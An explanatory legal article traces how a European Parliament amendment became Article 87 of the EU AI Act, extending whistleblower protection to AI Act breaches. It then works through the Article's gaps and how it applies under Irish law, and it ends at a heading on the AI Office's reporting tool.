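# How the European Parliament brought AI Act breaches under the EU Whistleblower Directive

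## What does the Whistleblower Directive protect, and why did the AI Act need a link to it?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, people who learn through their work that someone is breaking it can report the breach with legal protection against retaliation. This protection comes from Article 87 of the Act, a single sentence that began among the European Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024). The final text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to reports of AI Act breaches and the people who make them.

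The protection a whistleblower at an AI company can expect depends almost entirely on the older Whistleblower Directive, because the AI Act's sentence on whistleblowing creates no protection of its own.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Member states may give whistleblowers more protection than it requires. Each member state must write the Directive's rules into national law, a step called transposition. The deadline was 17 December 2021, with two more years for the rule on internal reporting channels at companies with 50 to 249 workers.

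### Who can report, and on what grounds

The Directive calls whistleblowers "reporting persons" and defines them as individuals who report or publicly disclose information on breaches that they acquired through work. They can be employees, civil servants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members (including non-executives), volunteers, trainees, or anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The protection also covers former staff for what they learned on the job and applicants for what they learned during recruitment.

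At an AI company, the Directive covers a freelancer who tests a model for dangerous behaviour and a person who labels training data for a subcontractor. It does not cover a customer who notices a breach while using a chatbot at home, because the customer has no work-related connection with the company.

The ban on retaliation also protects some people and companies connected to the reporting person: colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, companies that the reporting person owns or works for, and "facilitators", who help with the report in a work-related context. Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wrote a guide to the Directive for people in the AI industry. They point out that only individuals can be facilitators, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers gets no protection as a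 facilitator.

Under Article 6 of the Directive, a reporting person must have reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope, even if it later proves wrong. The information can be a reasonable suspicion, and it can concern a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will, or an attempt to hide one. Breaches include conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The person does not need good motives, but anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties.

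Until August 2026, the scope requirement was the difficulty for AI workers. An engineer could have the facts right and still lack protection if her employer broke a law that the Directive didn't cover and she had no good reason to think it was covered.

### Reporting inside, to an authority or in public

Private employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. Smaller companies are exempt unless they fall under certain financial, transport or offshore safety laws, or their member state decides after a risk assessment that they need one. Whoever runs the channel must keep the reporting person's identity confidential, acknowledge the report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, explaining what action the company has taken or plans to take and why.

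A person may report directly to the authority designated by the member state without first using the company's internal channel. Member states must, however, encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. The authority has seven days to acknowledge the report, unless the person asks it not to or an acknowledgement would put the person's identity at risk. It then has three months to give feedback, or six in duly justified cases. People who report to an EU institution, body, office or agency are protected on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

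The Directive protects people who go public only under narrow conditions. Article 15 protects a person who has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and has seen no appropriate action within the time limits. Koivula and Koch describe this condition as having reported "internally or externally", which is too broad, because someone who has complained only inside the company does not meet it.

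A person can skip the earlier steps if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it risks irreversible damage. They can also do so if they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. A researcher who believes that a model about to go on sale could cause irreversible harm has an argument under the first condition, but she would be relying on a court to agree later that her belief was reasonable.

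Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously is still protected if the employer later identifies them.

### Retaliation and trade secrets

Member states must prohibit every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. The Directive's examples include dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting across an industry, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and psychiatric referrals.

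Article 21 reverses the burden of proof. Employers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a report, so a ban on retaliation would give employees little protection if they had to prove the employer's motive. Suppose an engineer reports a breach in March and loses her job in May. She has to establish that she made the report and was dismissed. The court then presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. National law must also provide remedies and full compensation, with interim relief while the case is pending.

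Confidentiality is probably the larger worry in the AI industry, where most of what an insider could show to a regulator is a trade secret. The Directive deals with this in several places:

- A person who reports under its rules does not breach any restriction on disclosure, provided that he or she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.
- If the information includes trade secrets, the report counts as lawful under the EU's trade secrets directive as well.
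- Authorities that receive trade secrets may use them only as far as proper follow-up requires.
- No contract, company policy or arbitration clause can waive or limit these rights, so a non-disclosure agreement is no defence for the employer.

The word "necessary" limits what an employee can hand over. To show that a company never ran a safety test it claims to have run, an employee may well need to share internal test logs. Sharing the trained model would be much harder to justify. The Directive also does not protect obtaining the information through a separate crime, such as breaking into a computer system, and it does not change the rules on classified information or on legal and medical privilege.

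### Which breaches count

The Directive protects people only when they report breaches of certain laws, which make up its material scope. Article 2 names ten fields, among them public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, public health, consumer protection, and data protection together with network security. An annex lists the individual laws in each field. Article 2 also covers breaches that affect the EU's financial interests and breaches relating to the internal market, such as violations of competition and State aid rules. According to eucrim's *whistleblowing directive published*, a notice in a European law journal, legislators limited the scope to areas where they believed reports would improve enforcement.

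The Directive therefore covers dangerous or unethical conduct only if it breaches, or defeats the purpose of, a law within the Directive's scope. The EU adopted the Directive in October 2019, a year and a half before the AI Act was proposed, so the original annex could not have listed the Act. The annex still did not list it at the end of 2024.

The argument that the AI Act already fell within the Directive's scope looks weak. It relies on the Commission having based its proposal for the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is the EU's power to pass internal market rules. On a broad reading, any breach of the Act is then a breach "relating to the internal market". But many of the product and consumer laws in the Directive's annex are internal market measures too, and there would have been little point in listing them if the general phrase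 already covered them. The Commission did not treat the broad reading as settled either. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* records its warning that protection under the Directive would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026.

The Directive lets member states extend protection to other laws on their own initiative. Without a link to the AI Act, an insider who reported a breach of the Act might therefore have been protected in one country but not in another.

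### AI concerns before Article 87

Some AI concerns were reportable all along, because the conduct also broke a law in the annex. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, told readers that they might already have protection on this basis. The main routes were these:

- Product safety. The annex includes the 2001 directive on general product safety and, by reference, EU safety rules for manufactured goods such as machinery and toys. An engineer who knew that the AI component of a machine made it unsafe could report that. A chatbot sold as a stand-alone service fits these laws less easily.
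- Consumer protection. The annex includes the directives on unfair commercial practices and on contracts for digital content, so a company that misled consumers about what its AI product could do was within reach.
- Data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation is in the annex. Unlawful use of personal data to train a model was probably the clearest case of an AI concern with protection.
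- Network security. The annex includes the EU's 2016 directive on the subject, but that directive regulated particular services, such as cloud computing, and not AI developers as such.

These laws did not cover the duties that exist only in the AI Act. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists these duties in its description of the Commission's reporting tool: obligations concerning prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. An insider is most likely to come across breaches in three of these areas.

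Prohibited practices are uses of AI that the Act bans, such as social scoring and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children. Older laws partly covered this area. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal noted that existing data protection, consumer protection and digital services law could cover some manipulative uses of AI that the proposal would not ban.

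High-risk systems include those used by employers to select job applicants and by banks to judge creditworthiness. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider must meet requirements on data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider that falsified the technical documentation for a recruitment tool would breach the AI Act, but not necessarily data protection or product safety law. Showing that the tool discriminated against women would not have helped an insider either, because discrimination is not one of the Directive's ten fields.

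The gap was widest for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who finds inadequate cybersecurity in a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for general-purpose models with the most far-reaching potential effects. This violates Article 55 of the AI Act. Before the link, the employee would have had to present the problem as a breach of another law, and there might not have been one that applied.

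Article 87 extends the Directive only to conduct that the AI Act itself makes unlawful. The Act does not cover any research, testing or development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service, except testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. Whistleblowers can still use the Directive to report breaches of consumer protection and product safety law, since the Act leaves those laws unchanged.

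### The Commission's 2021 proposal

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, of April 2021, had no whistleblower clause. Its 89 recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law, do not mention whistleblowers or the 2019 Directive. The chapters on incident reporting, enforcement, confidentiality and penalties, where such a clause would naturally appear, do not mention them either. Articles 75 to 82 would have amended eight other laws, on subjects such as aviation security, marine equipment, railways and motor vehicles, but not the Whistleblower Directive. The Commission gave no reason for this in its memorandum.

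The omission mattered more because the proposal relied heavily on providers to police themselves. For most high-risk systems that were not part of a regulated product, the provider itself would assess whether the system met the requirements. Article 62 required providers to report serious incidents, and malfunctions that breached fundamental rights obligations, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Authorities would have access to training data and, where an assessment required it, to source code. But a provider that had misjudged or misreported its own system was unlikely to tell the authorities, and the proposal did not protect employees who did.

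## Where did the amendment come from, and who backed it?

Members of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group in the European Parliament, tabled the whistleblower clause on 13 June 2022. The Commission had published its proposal almost fourteen months earlier. Parliament later also adopted a recital on whistleblowers, which almost certainly came from a different group, The Left.

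Two committees jointly led Parliament's work on the AI Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). Each appointed a rapporteur, the member who steers a law through Parliament. IMCO chose Brando Benifei, an Italian in the S&D group, and LIBE chose Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal Renew group. The two wrote a draft report with changes to the Commission's text, and other members of the European Parliament (MEPs) then proposed amendments. Several other committees sent opinions suggesting changes, which the lead committees could accept or reject.

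### Amendment 2785

The clause first appears as Amendment 2785. Parltrack, an independent website that compiles Parliament's records, has the full text on its page *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The amendment would have added an Article 68d, under which the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of breaches of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. A year later Parliament adopted the sentence unchanged as Article 68e.

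The wording covers breaches by anyone with duties under the Act, not only providers. A bank employee who knows that her bank is misusing a credit-scoring system could rely on it, as could an engineer at the company that built the system.

An amendment can have several signatories, and Parltrack lists it under each of them. At least four MEPs signed this one, all from the S&D group:

- Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, from Portugal.
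- René Repasi, from Germany, according to Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*.
- Birgit Sippel, also from Germany, according to Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*.
- Marc Angel, from Luxembourg, according to Parltrack's *201 Amendments of Marc ANGEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

Others may also have backed the amendment. The four entries are identical and none marks a lead author, so the clause should not be credited to Leitão-Marques alone. Benifei belonged to the same group, which may have helped the clause in later negotiations, but that is a guess.

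### What the Socialists wanted it for

The entries for Amendment 2785 give no reasons. The best evidence of its purpose is what the same people tabled next to it.

All four also signed three other new articles for the same part of the Act. One would have let the Commission charge national authorities for investigations it took on. Another would have allowed non-profit organisations to complain on behalf of people harmed by AI systems, or on their own initiative. The third would have let consumers bring collective legal actions under the Act. The four also wanted higher fines. They proposed up to €50 million or 10% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, where the Commission had proposed €30 million or 6%.

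Repasi's list also includes amendment 2770, which covers cases where a national authority fails to enforce the Act. It would have let the Commission investigate the authority and, if the authority still did nothing, give orders directly to the company. One possible trigger was "well substantiated information from natural or legal persons". The amendment does not mention whistleblowers, but an employee of the company would be an obvious source of such information.

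Together, these amendments suggest that the group did not trust providers to police themselves, or national authorities to catch those that failed to. On that reading, the whistleblower clause was mainly an enforcement measure that would give authorities information they could not easily get otherwise.

There is also a case for reading the amendment as a measure for workers. Leitão-Marques, Sippel and Angel signed a recital stating that the Act would not affect labour law, collective bargaining or the right to strike. Most of that recital reappears as recital 2d of the mandate that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The four may have had both motives.

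The form of the whistleblowing clause is a little odd. The same MEPs proposed allowing collective consumer actions under the AI Act by adding the Act to the annex of the directive that governs those actions. For whistleblowing, they wrote into the AI Act that the Whistleblower Directive applies, without amending that directive's annex. An employee who read only the annex would therefore not learn that the Directive covers AI Act breaches. The difference may not have been deliberate, since Leitão-Marques and Angel proposed the consumer change twice, as Article 68c and Article 84a, which does not suggest very careful coordination.

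### Was there an earlier or a rival version?

Amendment 2785 is the earliest confirmed version of the clause, but an older one may exist. It could be in the rapporteurs' draft report, which the European Parliament (2022) dated 20 April, nearly eight weeks before the amendment. It could also be in the papers of the Legal Affairs Committee, where Leitão-Marques tabled amendments on 24 March 2022, many of them about ethical principles for AI.

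The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) cannot be the origin of the amendment, because the committee, whose rapporteur was the German MEP Axel Voss, delivered it on 12 September 2022, three months after the S&D members tabled their text. A similar clause in the opinion would still show wider support for the idea.

The article numbers do not reliably show who proposed what, because MEPs numbered their new articles independently. The June 2022 amendments contain several different versions of Article 68a and at least two of Article 68d. One version of Article 68d, Amendment 2784, would have let non-profit organisations act for individuals whose rights under the Act had been infringed, and did not concern whistleblowers. Parltrack lists it under Alviina Alametsä, a Finnish member of the Greens.

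Alametsä's amendments would have let anyone affected by an AI system complain to a supervisory authority, which would have had six months to decide. The person could also have gone to court if the authority failed to act, and claimed compensation from the company. None of her new articles after Article 68 extended the Whistleblower Directive.

These rights would have helped people affected by AI systems, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool. The applicant knows about the rejection but is unlikely to know that the provider falsified the tool's test results. An engineer at the provider might know, but she is not "affected" by the system in the ordinary sense, and a right to complain would not stop her employer from dismissing her. Rights for affected people and protection for whistleblowers therefore complement each other, and the absence of whistleblowers from Alametsä's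 new articles does not show that she or the Greens opposed protecting them.

### Recital 84c

Parliament's June 2023 text also included a recital on whistleblowers, 84c, adopted as Amendment 135. It almost certainly came from Amendment 766, which Parltrack lists under Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, though she may not have been the only signatory. Amendment 766 is dated 13 June 2022, the same date as the S&D clause.

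The wording of Recital 84c suggests that it came from Amendment 766. Both list academics, designers, developers, project contributors, auditors, product managers, engineers and economic operators. "Project contributors" is not a category in the Directive, and two drafters are very unlikely to have come up with this combination separately.

The S&D clause would have changed the law by extending the Directive to a new set of breaches. Konečná's recital claimed to describe existing law, stating that the Directive "has full application" to the people on the list when they learn that a provider has breached EU law. In her next recital, Amendment 768, she likewise noted that existing consumer directives apply to AI systems whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk.

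Amendment 766 would have had little effect by itself. It was a recital restating existing law, and a recital cannot add the AI Act to the laws the Directive covers.

Konečná's text was also narrower in that it covered only breaches by "a provider of AI system or its AI system". It left out, for example, a bank that misuses a system it has bought.

The recital might have made a difference to who counts as a whistleblower. Amendment 766 claimed protection for everyone on its list, including people the Directive's categories do not mention. For most people on the list, this changes nothing, because engineers, product managers and auditors are normally employees or contractors, whom the Directive already covers. The Directive's categories are also not exhaustive, because the words "at least" introduce them.

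It is open to argument whether the Directive protects academics who report breaches by companies they do not work for. Suppose a university researcher discovers a breach while testing a company's chatbot as part of her work. The company cannot fire her, but it could cut off her access to the model or withdraw funding from her laboratory. A recital naming academics would have strengthened her claim to protection against this, but it could not have settled the matter, because recitals guide interpretation without creating rights.

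### From the committees to the plenary vote

IMCO and LIBE debated the amendments on 30 June 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* puts their number at about 3,000 and reports that much of the discussion was about fundamental rights. Among so many amendments, a one-sentence clause applying an existing directive to a new law seems unlikely to have caused much dispute.

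The political groups then negotiated for months. In such talks, the rapporteurs and the other groups' negotiators merge competing amendments into compromise texts. These texts are public, but they do not show who pressed for a particular sentence, who objected, or what anyone got in return for accepting it. The S&D article and The Left's recital both remained after the negotiations, so the other negotiators at least tolerated them, and some may have been enthusiastic.

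The committees were due to vote on the whole report on 11 May 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. The European Parliament (2023) published the report on 22 May as A9-0188/2023. According to Parltrack, the plenary debated it on 13 June and voted the next day. Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The whistleblower article was Amendment 632 in the adopted text.

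The 499 MEPs who voted in favour were approving the whole package, so the total does not measure support for whistleblower protection at AI companies. The mandate also gave the Act a new definition of AI, exempted systems developed solely for scientific research, and added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the interests that the Act protects. An MEP could have voted in favour because of the research exemption while thinking the whistleblower clause unnecessary, or welcomed the clause but abstained over the rules on facial recognition.

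MEPs also had good tactical reason to support the package despite doubts about individual parts. The mandate was Parliament's opening position for talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and a large majority would give Parliament more leverage. Agence Europe was already quoting a call for a strong majority in June, before the committees had voted.

For the same reason, the 28 votes against in the final vote do not show that 28 members opposed protecting whistleblowers. A separate roll-call vote on Amendment 632 would be much better evidence of the groups' positions.

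Little can therefore be established about the groups. Individual S&D members proposed the article, and at least one member of The Left proposed what became the recital. The centre-right, liberal and right-wing groups may have supported the clause, opposed it at first or ignored it, and the result of 14 June is consistent with any of these.

There is also no firm evidence that an outside organisation asked for the clause or lobbied against it. The entries for Amendments 2785 and 766 name only MEPs, but an amendment carries the names of the members who table it even if someone else drafted it. Trade unions, companies and campaign groups routinely send MEPs suggested wording. The unusual list of professions in Amendment 766 could have come from one of these suggestions, though this is speculation.

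General statements about the AI Act do not show who supported or opposed this clause. An organisation that called for stronger enforcement of the Act in 2022 may not have wanted the clause, and a company that complained about the Act's burdens may not have objected to it. Koivula and Koch's guide to the finished law shows that the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative want insiders to know their rights, but it is not evidence that either organisation asked Parliament for the clause.

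## How did the amendment become Article 87, and what changed on the way?

The Council accepted Parliament's whistleblower article word for word just over three months after the June 2023 vote. Later drafts changed one word of the article and replaced the recital. Nobody added the AI Act to the annex of the Whistleblower Directive, so it is less certain that Article 87 protects employees of private companies in countries that have not updated their laws.

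### The Council's position

The Council's position had no whistleblower clause. The Council adopted this position, called the general approach, unanimously on 6 December 2022, six months before Parliament's vote. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 25 September, sets out the versions of each article in parallel columns, and the Council's column is empty next to Parliament's Article 68e.

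The governments' text also had no counterpart to the other articles in Parliament's new chapter on remedies, which included a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation of decisions made with AI. Because the governments had left out the whole subject, the lack of a whistleblower provision does not show that they objected to protecting whistleblowers in particular.

### The trilogues

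Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission held their first trilogue on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. They gave their technical staff a mandate to work on the entire proposal. A second trilogue followed on 18 July, and the staff then held ten more meetings before the Council's note of 25 September. The note lists Article 68e among the provisions discussed at those meetings and ready for political confirmation, so the provisional agreement on it dates from that summer.

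The draft agreement repeats Parliament's sentence exactly and gives "EP Mandate" as its origin. The row is yellow, meaning the two sides had provisionally agreed on the text, subject to final checks by Parliament.

The neighbouring articles fared differently:

- **Article 68a, the right to complain.** The draft opened it to any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement, but dropped the authority's duty to keep the complainant informed.
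- **Article 68b, the right to go to court against an authority.** The draft column was still blank.
- **Article 68c, the right to an explanation.** The draft removed harm to a person's "socio-economic well-being" from the grounds for requesting one.
- **Article 68d, on collective consumer actions.** The draft kept Parliament's text unchanged.

The Council thus accepted the two articles that linked the Act to existing directives, while the new individual rights needed more negotiation.

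There is no known public record of a debate about the whistleblower clause during the talks. The Council of the European Union recorded that national delegations made several comments on the provisional texts in September, but not who made them or which articles they concerned. The Council's presidency told the governments that it considered these texts compatible with their negotiating position, as revised in July. The governments probably accepted the clause easily partly because they had recently agreed to similar clauses in two other laws, on digital markets and crypto-assets.

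The third trilogue took place in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October. According to the Council of the European Union, negotiators endorsed "further less controversial parts" of the proposal but failed to agree on its scope or on which systems should count as high-risk. Article 68e was probably among the parts they endorsed, since it was on the list for confirmation.

The clause was therefore nearly settled before the final round of talks, which lasted more than 37 hours and produced a political agreement on 8 December, as Agence Europe reported. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. The chairs of the two lead committees, Anna Cavazzini of the Greens and Juan Fernando López Aguilar of the S&D group, then presented a compromise amendment to the plenary, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024). Parliament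 approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### What changed in the wording

The final text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, differs from the mandate adopted by the European Parliament mainly in the recital.

| | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 68e | 87 |
| What people can report | "breaches of this Regulation" | "infringements of this Regulation" |
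| Effect of the article | The Directive "shall apply" | The Directive "shall apply" |
| Recital | 84c | 172 |
| People named in the recital | Academics, designers, developers, project contributors, auditors, product managers, engineers and economic operators | "Persons acting as whistleblowers" |
| Violations covered by the recital | Breaches of EU law by a provider or its AI system | Infringements of the AI Act by anyone |

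The word "infringements" replaced "breaches" late in the process. *Reporting of Breaches and Protection of Reporting Persons* (2024), a web page with the version that the ambassadors endorsed in February, still has "breaches". The change probably came from the legal and linguistic editing that EU laws go through before publication.

Article 87 applies the Directive as a whole, including its definitions, so the change from "breaches" to "infringements" should not narrow the protection. An employer might argue that it does, because the Directive's "breaches" include conduct that merely defeats a rule's purpose, and "infringements" could sound narrower. However, Parliament had used the two words interchangeably. Recital 84a of its mandate stated that people should be able to report infringements to their national authority, and recital 77b that the authority's staff should keep such reports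 confidential.

The list of occupations disappeared earlier. The February 2024 version of the recital already referred simply to persons acting as whistleblowers.

### Does losing the list narrow the protection?

It narrows very little, because the Directive itself determines who is protected, and it already covers the engineers, product managers and others on the list who work for an AI company.

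Academics lose a useful argument for protection, but the Directive may still cover them. Under Article 5, the breach can be in an organisation with which the person was "in contact" through work. The same article defines a work-related context as work activities of any nature in which the person could suffer retaliation for reporting. A university researcher who tests a company's model under an agreement with the company fits these definitions fairly well. One who has only used the company's public chatbot has a weaker case without Parliament's list.

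The list included "economic operators", but many of them are companies and so could not be reporting persons under the Directive, which limits that status to individuals.

The new recital is broader in one respect, because it is no longer limited to breaches by providers. An employer that only used an AI system might have cited that limit against its own staff.

### The missing annex entry

Parliament's mandate kept the mismatch from the S&D amendments. Its Article 68d added the AI Act to the annex of the Representative Actions Directive (EU) 2020/1828, which covers collective consumer actions, but its Article 68e did not amend the Whistleblower Directive's annex.

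The difference remained in the final law. The AI Act's full title, cited in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists nine laws that the Act amends, but the Whistleblower Directive is not among them. Eight of the nine were already in the Commission's proposal, and the other is the Representative Actions Directive.

Other EU laws both apply the Whistleblower Directive and amend its annex. The Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms, applies the Directive in Article 43 and amends the annex in Article 51. The 2023 regulation on crypto-assets does the same in Articles 116 and 147. The EU's consolidated text of the Directive lists the Digital Markets Act under privacy and network security and the crypto-assets regulation under financial services.

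By the end of 2024, six laws had amended the Whistleblower Directive. One of them, the directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, is dated 13 June 2024, the same day as the AI Act. Legislators were therefore still using the Whistleblower Directive's annex when they adopted the AI Act. No public explanation for the omission is known, and the negotiators who accepted Parliament's sentence unchanged may have overlooked it.

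The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and two other regulations, offered a chance to correct this, but it does not amend the Whistleblower Directive. Parliament adopted its position on the text on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before Article 87 began to apply.

An annex entry can do more than clarify the law. The crypto-assets entry, for example, required crypto firms with fewer than 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. The AI Act would more naturally have gone under product safety, where the usual 50-worker threshold applies, so leaving it out of the annex probably made no difference to small AI companies.

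### Is Article 87 enough against a private employer?

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company reports a breach of the AI Act and is then dismissed. Her country's whistleblower law protects reports about a fixed list of EU laws, and the national parliament has not added the AI Act to that list. It is uncertain whether she could rely on Article 87 in court.

Her best argument is that the AI Act is a regulation. Regulations apply directly in every member state, can create rights and duties between private parties, and override conflicting national law. Article 87 sets no deadline for national legislation, which suggests that the legislators meant it to work without such legislation. A later EU law can also widen the scope of an earlier one without amending the earlier law's annex.

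Recital 103 of the Digital Markets Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 103* (2025), supports her. Under the recital, the annex entry serves "to enhance legal certainty". Member states should reflect it in their national laws, but their doing so "is not a condition for the applicability of that Directive" to reports of breaches. On this view, the sentence in the regulation extends the Directive, and the annex entry only makes the extension easier to find. Article 87 contains the same kind of sentence.

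The employer would reply that the Directive is addressed to member states. Much of it consists of instructions to governments, such as to provide compensation and penalise retaliation. Since its *Marshall* judgment of 1986, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. Article 87 may extend the Directive to AI Act breaches, but arguably the Directive remains a set of instructions to governments. On this view, the engineer's complaint is against the state that failed to update its law.

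The employer could add that recital 103 belongs to a different law, which did amend the annex, and that a recital cannot create rights. The AI Act's own recital 172 does not address national transposition.

The engineer has the better argument about scope. If AI Act breaches remained outside the Directive until someone amended its annex, Article 87 would have no effect, and courts avoid readings that make a provision pointless. The employer's argument about private parties is harder to answer, but an annex entry would not have resolved it, because the annex is part of the Directive and also depends on national law to bind private employers. The main practical value of an entry would have been to give member states a clear prompt to update their laws.

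A court could build on existing national law, since every member state had adopted a whistleblower law on paper by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. It would have to decide whether that law extends to reports about the AI Act, which would depend largely on how the law defines its scope. If the law protects reports of any breach covered by the Directive, it can cover AI Act breaches automatically. If it uses a closed list, extending protection is harder. National courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can, but they do not have to give it a meaning that its wording rules out.

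Someone who works for a public body is in a stronger position, because individuals can rely on clear and unconditional provisions of a directive against the state. A hospital employee who is dismissed for reporting the misuse of a diagnostic system might therefore win against a public hospital but would lose against a private one. If she worked for a private hospital, she could still seek damages from the state for failing to update the law, but this would mean a second legal dispute and would not get her job back.

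## What does Article 87 give someone who works for an AI provider?

Article 87 protects insiders who report breaches of the AI Act, but the strength of that legal protection depends on where they work, whom they tell and which rule the company has broken.

Suppose a security engineer in Dublin works for the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. She discovers that an intruder could copy the model, because the company never secured some of the servers that hold it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of such models to protect them adequately, so she has probably found a breach of the Act.

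### Irish law since July 2026

The doubt over whether Article 87 binds private employers should not affect her, because Ireland has updated its own law. Section 62 of the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), passed by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, applies Ireland's whistleblower law to reports of AI Act infringements and to the people who make them. Its wording closely follows Article 87. The Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the section into operation on 31 July, two days before Article 87 began to apply.

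She would probably have had some protection anyway, because Ireland's whistleblower law is wider than the Directive. The *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission to October 2023, covers a failure to comply with "any legal obligation" except those in the worker's own contract, and the duties in the AI Act are legal obligations.

In Ireland, Article 87 matters most for reports to EU bodies, because Irish law protects those reports only if the information falls within the Directive's scope. Before August 2026, an engineer who told her employer about an Article 55 breach had a strong claim to protection. If she had told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, her claim would have been much weaker.

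### What she must believe, and whom she can tell

The engineer must have learned the information through her work and must reasonably believe that it tends to show wrongdoing. She does not have to prove that the security was inadequate. In a dispute, the law presumes that her disclosure qualifies for protection unless someone proves otherwise.

Under the Irish law, a matter does not count as a wrongdoing if the worker's job is to detect it, unless it involves an act or omission by the employer. The company could argue that it pays her to find weaknesses. But leaving the servers unsecured is an omission by the company, so this exception should not apply to her.

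Some recipients come with further conditions:

| Recipient | What else she must reasonably believe | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Nothing more | None |
| A lawyer or trade union official | Nothing more | She is seeking legal advice |
| The Protected Disclosures Commissioner | The information and any allegation are substantially true | None |
| The EU's AI Office | The information is true and within the Directive's scope | None |
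| Anyone else, such as a journalist | The information and any allegation are substantially true | An earlier report, or special circumstances such as imminent danger |

Irish ministers can also designate regulators as "prescribed persons", who receive reports about their own field. Koivula and Koch noted in 2025 that Ireland had not designated one for AI. In June 2026, the Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* added bodies for retirement savings, gambling and maritime regulation, but none for AI. Unless a later order has changed this, the Commissioner is the safer national route. Ireland's Ombudsman holds that office and can pass a report on to a suitable body.

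The AI Office is the natural recipient for reports of Article 55 breaches because it supervises the model. It has been able to enforce certain rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*. Koivula and Koch expected whistleblowers to get the strongest protection by reporting to national authorities, which could then refer cases to Brussels. Their expectation applies less in Ireland, where a 2023 amendment protects reports made directly to EU bodies.

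If nobody acts on her report, Irish law lets her go public on easier terms than the Directive requires. She can do so once an internal report has brought no appropriate action within the time limit, even if she has never approached an authority. If she has already reported to an EU body, the Irish text sets no waiting period. The omission may be a drafting error, and she would be wise to see a lawyer before relying on it.

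### If the company dismisses her

The engineer can claim unfair dismissal even if she has worked there for less than the usual minimum of one year. The ceiling on compensation is 260 weeks' pay instead of the usual 104. On a salary of €100,000, the higher ceiling is about €500,000. The award can be up to 25% lower if getting the wrongdoing investigated was not her main motive. She can also ask for interim relief while the claim is pending.

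Irish law reverses the burden of proof for retaliation short of dismissal, such as a demotion, as the Directive requires. In dismissal cases, it already generally requires the employer to justify its decision. The worker could instead sue the person who harmed her for damages, but she cannot pursue both claims against the same person over the same matter.

Retaliation is also a crime in Ireland, punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 and up to two years in prison. Managers who consented to it can be personally liable. Knowingly making a false report is a crime too, with a fine of up to €100,000 and up to two years in prison.

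These penalties may deter a company, but they do not guarantee that she can continue her career. She would get compensation after a legal dispute, and five years' pay may not make up for losing her place in a small and very well-paid industry.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

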